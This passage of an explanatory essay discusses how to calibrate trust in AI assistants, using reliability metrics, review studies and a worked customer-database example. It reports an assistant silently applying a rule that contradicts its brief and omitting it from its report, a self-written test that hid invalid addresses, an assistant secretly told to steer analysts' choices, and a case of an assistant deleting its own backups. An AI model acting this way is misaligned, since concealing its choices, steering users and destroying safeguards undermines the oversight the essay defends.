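Atlas makes decisions easier to find by drawing the run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show which options the assistant pursued, postponed or ruled out. Each ruled-out option includes the assistant's recorded reason. The average run in the study had 22 postponed options and six ruled-out ones. A user can also arrange the results in several ways, such as a table or a timeline, and trace a finding back to the step that produced it.

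For the main test, 14 researchers each submitted two research questions, and the assistant did a long run on each question. The researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat window and a file viewer. Both workspaces contained the full transcript, including the rejected options. The median rating for understanding the assistant's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Reported workload on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace.

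Six of the participants then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the assistant had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

This example is promising, but the study measured how well people felt they understood a run, not whether they caught more errors. The Microsoft display also made people feel more confident, but they caught no more errors with it. The reasons in the tree are also the assistant's own account of its choices. Atlas may still help users see that there was a choice. In the database project, a branch labelled "match by name and address: ruled out because many addresses contain errors" would have shown the manager that the assistant had considered the safer rule and rejected it.

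### Who has time to review

Even with good displays, someone still has to spend time checking the work. The people Suh and colleagues interviewed typically took between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of a run. As assistants produce more work, the total time needed to check it grows, but the number of people who can do the checking may not grow with it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company approached that goal only in April 2026, ten months later.

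Review did not keep pace. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were reviewing more pull requests than people were.

The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. This is some evidence that quality did not fall, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught mistakes or because many of the changes did not need a person's attention. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and each reviewer now had twice as many changes to check. Because there were twice as many changes, a flat rate also means about twice as many reversals. Results may differ at other firms, since this company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI and its developers chose when to adopt it.

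Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the completed pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. But the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

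The manager has no colleagues to share the checking with, so she has to choose what to look at. If she spent 30 seconds on each of 160 merges and 20 seconds on each of 300 emails, she would need three hours to check a run that took 40 minutes.

### A worked check of one project

Suppose the manager gave the assistant her fuller brief, which allows a merge only when the full name and postal address both match. The assistant worked in a copy of the database and reports that it merged 160 pairs of records, corrected every address and saved 300 emails as drafts. It does not mention that many old records contain only a first initial, or that it therefore treated any two first names with the same initial as a match.

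She starts with the brief, because it records what she wanted before she saw a plausible result. She checks each line against the data or the software itself instead of the assistant's report.

| Line of the brief | The assistant's report | What she checks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of records falls by the number of merges | 4,120 records became 3,960 | Counts the records in the backup and in the copy | The figures are correct |
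| The courier's software accepts every address | All addresses are valid | Loads the addresses into the courier's software | It rejects 12 |
| Billing stays as it was | No changes | Nothing, because the assistant's login cannot change billing | No check needed |
| No email goes out without her approval | 300 drafts saved | Opens the mail service's queue and its list of sent messages | Nothing has gone out |

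The 12 bad addresses had passed a test that the assistant wrote itself, using a definition of a valid address that differed slightly from the courier's. She would not have found them by reading the report or the test results.

Next she picks ten merged pairs at random, without letting the assistant choose them, and looks up the original records in the backup. All ten seem fine. In the original run, where 40 of 160 merges were wrong, a sample of ten would have included at least one bad pair about 95% of the time. She can therefore be fairly sure that the new run doesn't have errors on that scale, but she can't rule out a rarer mistake.

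She then asks the assistant to list every rule and assumption it used, with the number of records each one affected and an example. For each item, she considers what else the assistant could have assumed and whether that would change the result. Most are harmless, such as writing "Street" out in full, but one is that first names match if they start with the same letter, which contradicts her brief.

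She now knows where to look, so she asks for every merged pair in which both records give a full first name and the names differ. Of the 12 such pairs, three are the same person under a short name, such as Kate and Katherine, and nine are different people, such as Maria and Martin Olsen. A random sample of ten would have missed all nine about 55% of the time, and even a sample of 30 would have done so about 15% of the time.

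The assistant might have left this rule off its list, just as the models in AgentMonBench overlooked many important choices. So the manager should also sort the merges by how much the original names and addresses differ, and read the most different pairs first. This check doesn't depend on the assistant's account of its work, and it would have put Maria and Martin near the top.

All these checks take about half an hour. Reversing the nine bad merges would not be enough, because the same rule may have joined "J. Carter" to the wrong Carter, and nobody can tell from the records. She has the assistant start again from a fresh copy, using the rule in her brief and not merging any record that gives only an initial for the first name. She then repeats the count, the courier test and the search for dissimilar pairs. The list of customers whose records changed is now different, so the assistant drafts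 the emails again, and she checks the new recipients before she approves the batch.

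## Deciding how much to hand over next time

The emails have gone out, and the manager plans to repeat the clean-up next month. She could supervise the assistant as closely as she did this time or leave more of the work to it. She can base her decision on what the assistant has done for her so far and on reports of much harder things the same model has done elsewhere.

For tasks like those the assistant has already done, a user should rely on its record, which shows how it performs with her data, instructions and software. A demonstration shows that success is possible, which is a good reason to try a new kind of task, but with supervision still in place. The user's own record with the assistant is short and probably contains no disasters, so she can't use it to estimate how likely one is. She can learn more about that from deliberate tests.

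### Matching trust to reliability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a system too little lose its benefits, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

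Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person may trust an assistant and still not use it if explaining the job would take longer than doing it. Control depends on reliance, so for practical purposes a user's trust is calibrated if she relies on the assistant as much as its reliability on the task justifies.

A manager's trust in an assistant should match its reliability on each kind of task, not just its average. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of addresses right and 70% of merges. If the manager treats it as about 85% reliable at everything, she will waste time checking addresses and let bad merges through. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that differs between the functions of a system, and temporal specificity for trust that changes when the system's capability does, for example after a provider replaces the model.

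Lee and See write that trust can be based on a system's past performance, on knowledge of how it works, and on knowledge of what its designers intended. They report that trust based on only one of these can be volatile. Because the manager knows that the assistant once matched first names by their initials, she can predict which merges are likely to go wrong next time, which she couldn't do from a count of past failures.

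### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to a given level. In May 2026 it estimated this length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but only 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore makes the longest suitable task less than a fifth as long.

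Most users want a success rate above 80%. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time the length of the task doubles. Extending that curve through the two published points gives a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and about four minutes at 99%. This is a rough extrapolation, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and its tasks mostly involve software. It still shows that tasks must be much shorter than the headline horizon for the work to be right nearly every time.

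A score can also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The manager uses different software from either of these, for a different kind of work, so neither score predicts how her next run will go.

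The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of tasks, just as it does with the number of steps. At 90% success per task, the chance of eight independent successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Researchers use two measures to separate occasional success from consistent success. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. For a task with a success rate of *p*,

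pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains how to estimate pass@*k* from a larger set of trials by considering every possible group of *k* trials. Suppose an assistant succeeds in seven of ten trials. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. Only one group contains all failures, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 119/120, or about 99%. Thirty-five groups contain all successes, so pass^3, the chance that all three attempts succeed, is 35/120, or about 29%. A seller who needs one good result for a demonstration can therefore expect to get it within three attempts, even though a customer who needs three in a row will usually not get them.

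### What repeated trials have found

Many published scores come from a single attempt at each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises this practice after running 500 tasks ten times each. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted 87 tasks five times each. It solved 24 of them at least once, but only 12 on all five attempts. A single attempt at each task would have counted some of the other 12 as solved and some as failed, depending on luck.

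Across all attempts, the model succeeded 19.3% of the time. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded five times in a row on about 0.03% of them, but it did so on 13.8%. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, so the simple formula for eight in a row would have given estimates that were far too low for those tasks and too high for the rest. By repeating her own tasks, the manager can find out which ones the model does consistently well.

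*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an assistant solves consistently, inconsistently or never. The inconsistent tasks are the riskiest for users, because a good first result encourages them to rely on the assistant the next time, when it may fail. Users soon stop asking for tasks that it always fails.

Consistency also varies with the kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave AI systems three attempts at each analytical task, in categories labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable in "stop" and steadier in "go", while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. GPT-6 Astra was steady in "stop", getting all three attempts right on every task it got right at least once. In "divert", 11 of 13 systems got no task right all three times, and the best did so on only 11% of tasks. The failures recurred across attempts, so a user could not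 have fixed them by asking the system to try again.

Newer models are more capable, but they may not be much steadier. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks, which involved web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers measured four things:

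- consistency, or whether repeated attempts give the same result
- robustness, or whether the assistant copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded requests
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm it does when it does so

One score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the assistant's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the assistant always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An assistant that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36.

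Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Most models coped well with the technical faults that the researchers introduced, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. If the manager rewrites her brief next month, she can't assume that last month's result still applies. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do the same task.

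The findings on confidence affect which results the manager should check. Recent models are better calibrated: when they state 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that is right 80% of the time could state 80% confidence on every task, which wouldn't help her find the wrong results. On the general tasks, recent models were not noticeably better than earlier ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some were worse.

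Newer models succeed more often, despite the flat reliability scores. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, so an assistant that fails every time earns full marks for consistent outcomes. The complaint is that users still can't tell which attempts will fail. The scores are limited evidence, because the study covered only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each.

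### What a clean record proves

Suppose an assistant has completed 100 similar tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3%, and a worse assistant would have been even less likely to produce a clean record. The manager can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3%. The limit after *n* clean tasks is roughly 3/*n*, except when *n* is small:

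| Clean tasks in a row | Highest failure rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

She would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would take 12 years at one task per working day. The true rate may be well below the limit, but she can't tell that from the record.

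Even these limits are too optimistic, because they hold only if the manager notices every failure. Participants in the third Microsoft study caught 13 of 24 wrong results. If she catches the same share, a record of 100 apparent successes is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.4%.

The calculation also treats each task as a separate trial. In the original database run, one rule caused 40 bad merges, so she learns little more from the 160 merges about how the assistant chooses rules than she would from a single trial. If she does a clean-up every month and counts runs instead of merges, she will have 12 trials after a year. Twelve runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

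The tasks need to be similar too. If 95 of the 100 were easy and five were hard, she has only five successes on hard tasks, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. A new kind of task has no record. An updated model has only an indirect record, because its predecessor did the work and the new version may handle the same instructions differently.

Rare, severe failures make it hardest to decide how much to delegate. Suppose an assistant has a one in 1,000 chance per task of destroying data that would cost the firm $50,000 to replace. The average loss is $50 per task. If delegating a task saves the manager $30 of work, she loses $20 per task on average, yet she has about a 90% chance of seeing 100 tasks without any data being destroyed. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because a 1% chance of catastrophe can go unnoticed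 in an average if the system behaves well the rest of the time.

The manager could learn more about rare faults from a provider's published incident data than from her own experience. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its internal assistants made in August 2026, and its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000. A blocked decision isn't necessarily harmful, and the manager's work is different, but at that rate, with one 60-step run every working day, she would see a blocked decision about once in three years.

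### What demonstrations and tests add

A demonstration is good evidence that a capability exists. If a model has combined two large databases correctly once, the manager knows it can do the task, which she couldn't have learned from any number of corrected addresses. Likewise, one credible case of an assistant deleting its own backups shows that she needs to protect hers, even if her assistant has never tried it.

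A demonstration is weak evidence of how often to expect the same result. The person who gives it usually chooses the task and can discard failed attempts. A model that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the audience may see only a successful attempt.

A deliberate test can repeat a situation that rarely comes up in ordinary work. Suppose one customer record in 500 contains a particular trap, such as a father and son with the same name and address, and the assistant gets the trap wrong 20% of the time, for an overall error rate of one in 2,500. Ordinary work on 100 unrelated records would reveal the problem only about 4% of the time, but 20 staged copies of the trap, with the names and addresses varied, would reveal it almost 99% of the time. This assumes that the 20 results are independent. If the assistant applies one rule to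 all 20 copies, the tester needs fresh runs of the assistant as well as fresh examples.

The manager can build such a test from the last project. She takes 60 pairs of records that she has already sorted by hand, including the couples, the short names and the lone initials, and has the assistant sort them in a copy of the database. A simple program compares its answers with hers. She then repeats the run ten times, with the brief worded differently in some runs. This takes almost none of her time. Ten clean runs can't rule out a rare fault, but they make it unlikely that the assistant chooses a bad rule a third of the time.

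A test can only include traps that someone has already thought of, and others will come up in ordinary work. She probably wouldn't have included married couples before the first mistake. She should therefore add each new failure to the test and keep checking real results.

Safety-critical industries can't rely on a track record alone either. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the arithmetic above, establishing that rate would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. Regulators therefore also demand evidence about how a system works and how it behaves in extreme conditions.

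### How trust grows with use

People give AI assistants more freedom as they gain experience using them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's February study, in which new users of Claude Code let it work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

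The favourable reading is that experienced users supervise better. A beginner who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the assistant work and steps in when something looks wrong. On this account, people monitor the assistant more actively as they come to trust it.

Alternatively, users may become complacent as they gain experience. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, and they probably set harder tasks. Suppose 10% of beginners' turns go wrong, and 30% of experienced users' turns do. Even if every interruption caught a bad turn, beginners would be stopping half of their bad turns and experienced users less than a third. The Decoder comments that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

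The published rates aren't enough to choose between these readings, because they don't show which turns needed an interruption. The two groups also differ in more than experience, since people who had bad results may have stopped using the product before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Part of the rise may therefore come from users who wanted more automation from the start and eventually changed the setting.

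Research on attention gives some reason to fear complacency. Bainbridge warned that people pay less attention to a system that has long behaved well, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people monitored automation whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This surprising result suggests that a trusting attitude isn't the main problem, though even the high scorers missed nearly half the failures.

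Inc. Russia reports a similar warning from a professor at Drexel University, who says that when an AI system works reliably for months, employees can learn that checking rarely changes the result.

Experts can also lose some independence without noticing. Three researchers at Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, each analyst had to make four choices, each between two reasonable methods. The researchers picked one option at random and secretly told the assistant to favour it. They also told the assistant not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

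The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the assistant argued for the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the assistant's.

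Both options were reasonable, so following the assistant was not a mistake, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* points out that the experiment covered a single task with assistants set up to take sides. The result still makes any record of the user's own approvals less reliable. If the manager tends to come round to the assistant's view of what a duplicate is, a year without corrections shows that they agreed but doesn't establish that the merges were right. She should decide what she wants before she hears the assistant's argument, and score its work against outside facts, such as returned parcels and customer complaints.

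### How far to go

Anthropic concluded from its February study that the freedom users give models "lags behind what they can handle". The Decoder reports that the company calls this a deployment overhang, and that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument. All three companies gain if customers delegate more.

The claim relies on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length was about 45 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and whether that is acceptable to a user depends on the consequences of failure.

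Suppose a task would take the manager *T* minutes, and checking the assistant's result would take *c* minutes. If the result is wrong, she notices, does the task herself, and spends another *D* minutes repairing the damage. Delegating saves time on average when

*p* × *T* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

With a five-hour task, a 20-minute check and a 50% chance of success, delegating saves time on average as long as *D* is less than 260 minutes. For a market summary that she can throw away, *D* is zero, and she should let the assistant try even though it will fail half the time. If a failure would take two days to repair, she should do the task herself. Anthropic is therefore probably right about work that is easy to check and discard, but not about tasks where the user can't recognise a failure or can't tolerate one.

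Users' own accounts support the same conclusion. In the OpenClaw posts that Ma and colleagues analysed, writers described getting what mattered to them in 67.7% of posts about how well the assistant did its task, but in only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People rarely post about a risk that isn't bothering them, so the second figure exaggerates the problem. Even so, a user can be delighted with an assistant's work and still have good reason not to give it more access.

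Inc. Russia reports that, in sessions with Claude inside Anthropic, assistants spend 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. A company that sees this figure will have a commercial reason to want its staff to supervise less. But the figure alone doesn't show that the checks are excessive, because waiting matters little on a minor task and a great deal when it holds up a whole team.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the opposing side in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code without limits that people set beforehand. They compare the benefits and risks of AI systems at several levels of autonomy and conclude that the risks to people increase as people give up more control. They want developers to build systems that leave people some control.

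Giving an assistant more freedom generally adds risk, but it can reduce risk when it takes a person out of a job that people do badly. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier that replaced approval prompts with automatic approval stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the classifier is a limit set by people, and that somebody can still switch off the assistant.

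Their case is strongest for these outer limits, which include a narrow login, a spending cap, a protected backup and a working stop control. These limits take little effort, and they matter most in failures too rare to show up in anyone's record. A manager whose assistant has completed 300 tasks without a problem has evidence that she can check less often, but almost none about what would happen if the assistant could delete her backups, because it has never been able to.

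The slogans make the two positions sound more opposed than they are. One is mainly about how long an assistant should work between checks, while the other is about removing all fixed limits. A manager could accept both and let the assistant work overnight in a copy of her database. The positions would conflict if a developer claimed that its model was reliable enough to need no limits. To support that claim from experience alone, the developer would need an enormous record of work under realistic conditions and would have to reassess the model's reliability with each new version.

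### Widening and narrowing autonomy

The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, asks what level of autonomy a task deserves and what verification makes that level defensible. Applied to the manager's firm, this means keeping a separate record for each type of task. One way to do it is as follows:

1. **Group similar tasks.** Tasks belong together if they use the same kind of data and the same method and have the same worst outcome. Correcting an address and merging two customers are separate types, even if the assistant does both in one run.
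2. **Set an acceptable failure rate.** Divide the time that delegating one task saves by the time that a failure costs, then halve the result as a margin for error. If the assistant saves 3 minutes per address and a wrong address costs 30 minutes, the break-even rate is 10% and the target is 5%.
3. **Check everything until the record is long enough.** The number of clean tasks she needs is about 3 divided by the target, or 60 for a target of 5%. She also runs a test with difficult cases whose answers she knows.
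4. **Widen one thing at a time.** She can check fewer results, allow longer runs or grant a new permission, but if she does all three at once she won't know which of them caused a failure.
5. **Keep checking a random sample.** Now and then, someone else adds a known error to the sample. If she misses it, she should discount the successes that she has recorded since she last caught one.
6. **Narrow quickly.** After one severe failure, or two ordinary ones in the last 30 results she checked, she goes back to checking everything.
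7. **Test again after an update.** When the provider changes the model, she repeats the test and checks the next 30 results in full.

The rule of two failures in 30 will sometimes raise false alarms. An assistant with a true failure rate of 3% would trigger it in about 23% of stretches of 30, and she would do some unnecessary checking. An assistant whose failure rate had risen to 15% would trigger it about 95% of the time. A false alarm takes up only an hour or so of her time, so a sensitive rule is reasonable.

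For her own work, the procedure might produce these arrangements:

| Type of task | At first | Evidence for widening | Afterwards | Limit that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a postal address | She checks every one | 60 correct in a row, and 20 difficult test addresses | She checks one in five | The assistant can't open billing |
| Refund up to $20 | She approves every one | 60 correct in a row | The assistant pays refunds itself and she checks one in five | The payment system stops at $100 a week |
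| Merge duplicates | She makes all the checks from the last project | Ten clean test runs, then three clean real ones | She reads the 20 most different pairs and 20 random ones | The assistant works in a copy, and she keeps a backup |
| Email customers about changes | She approves the whole batch | None | No change | Nothing goes out without her |

The refunds and addresses come up often enough that a few weeks' record is useful evidence. The merges run only monthly, and three runs prove very little by themselves, so she relies mostly on the test runs and on being able to discard the copy.

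The last row stays the same because approval takes so little time. On the earlier figures, checking a batch of emails is worth her two minutes if at least about 1.2% of batches contain a fault. She would need around 240 clean batches to establish that the rate is lower, which would take 20 years at one batch a month.
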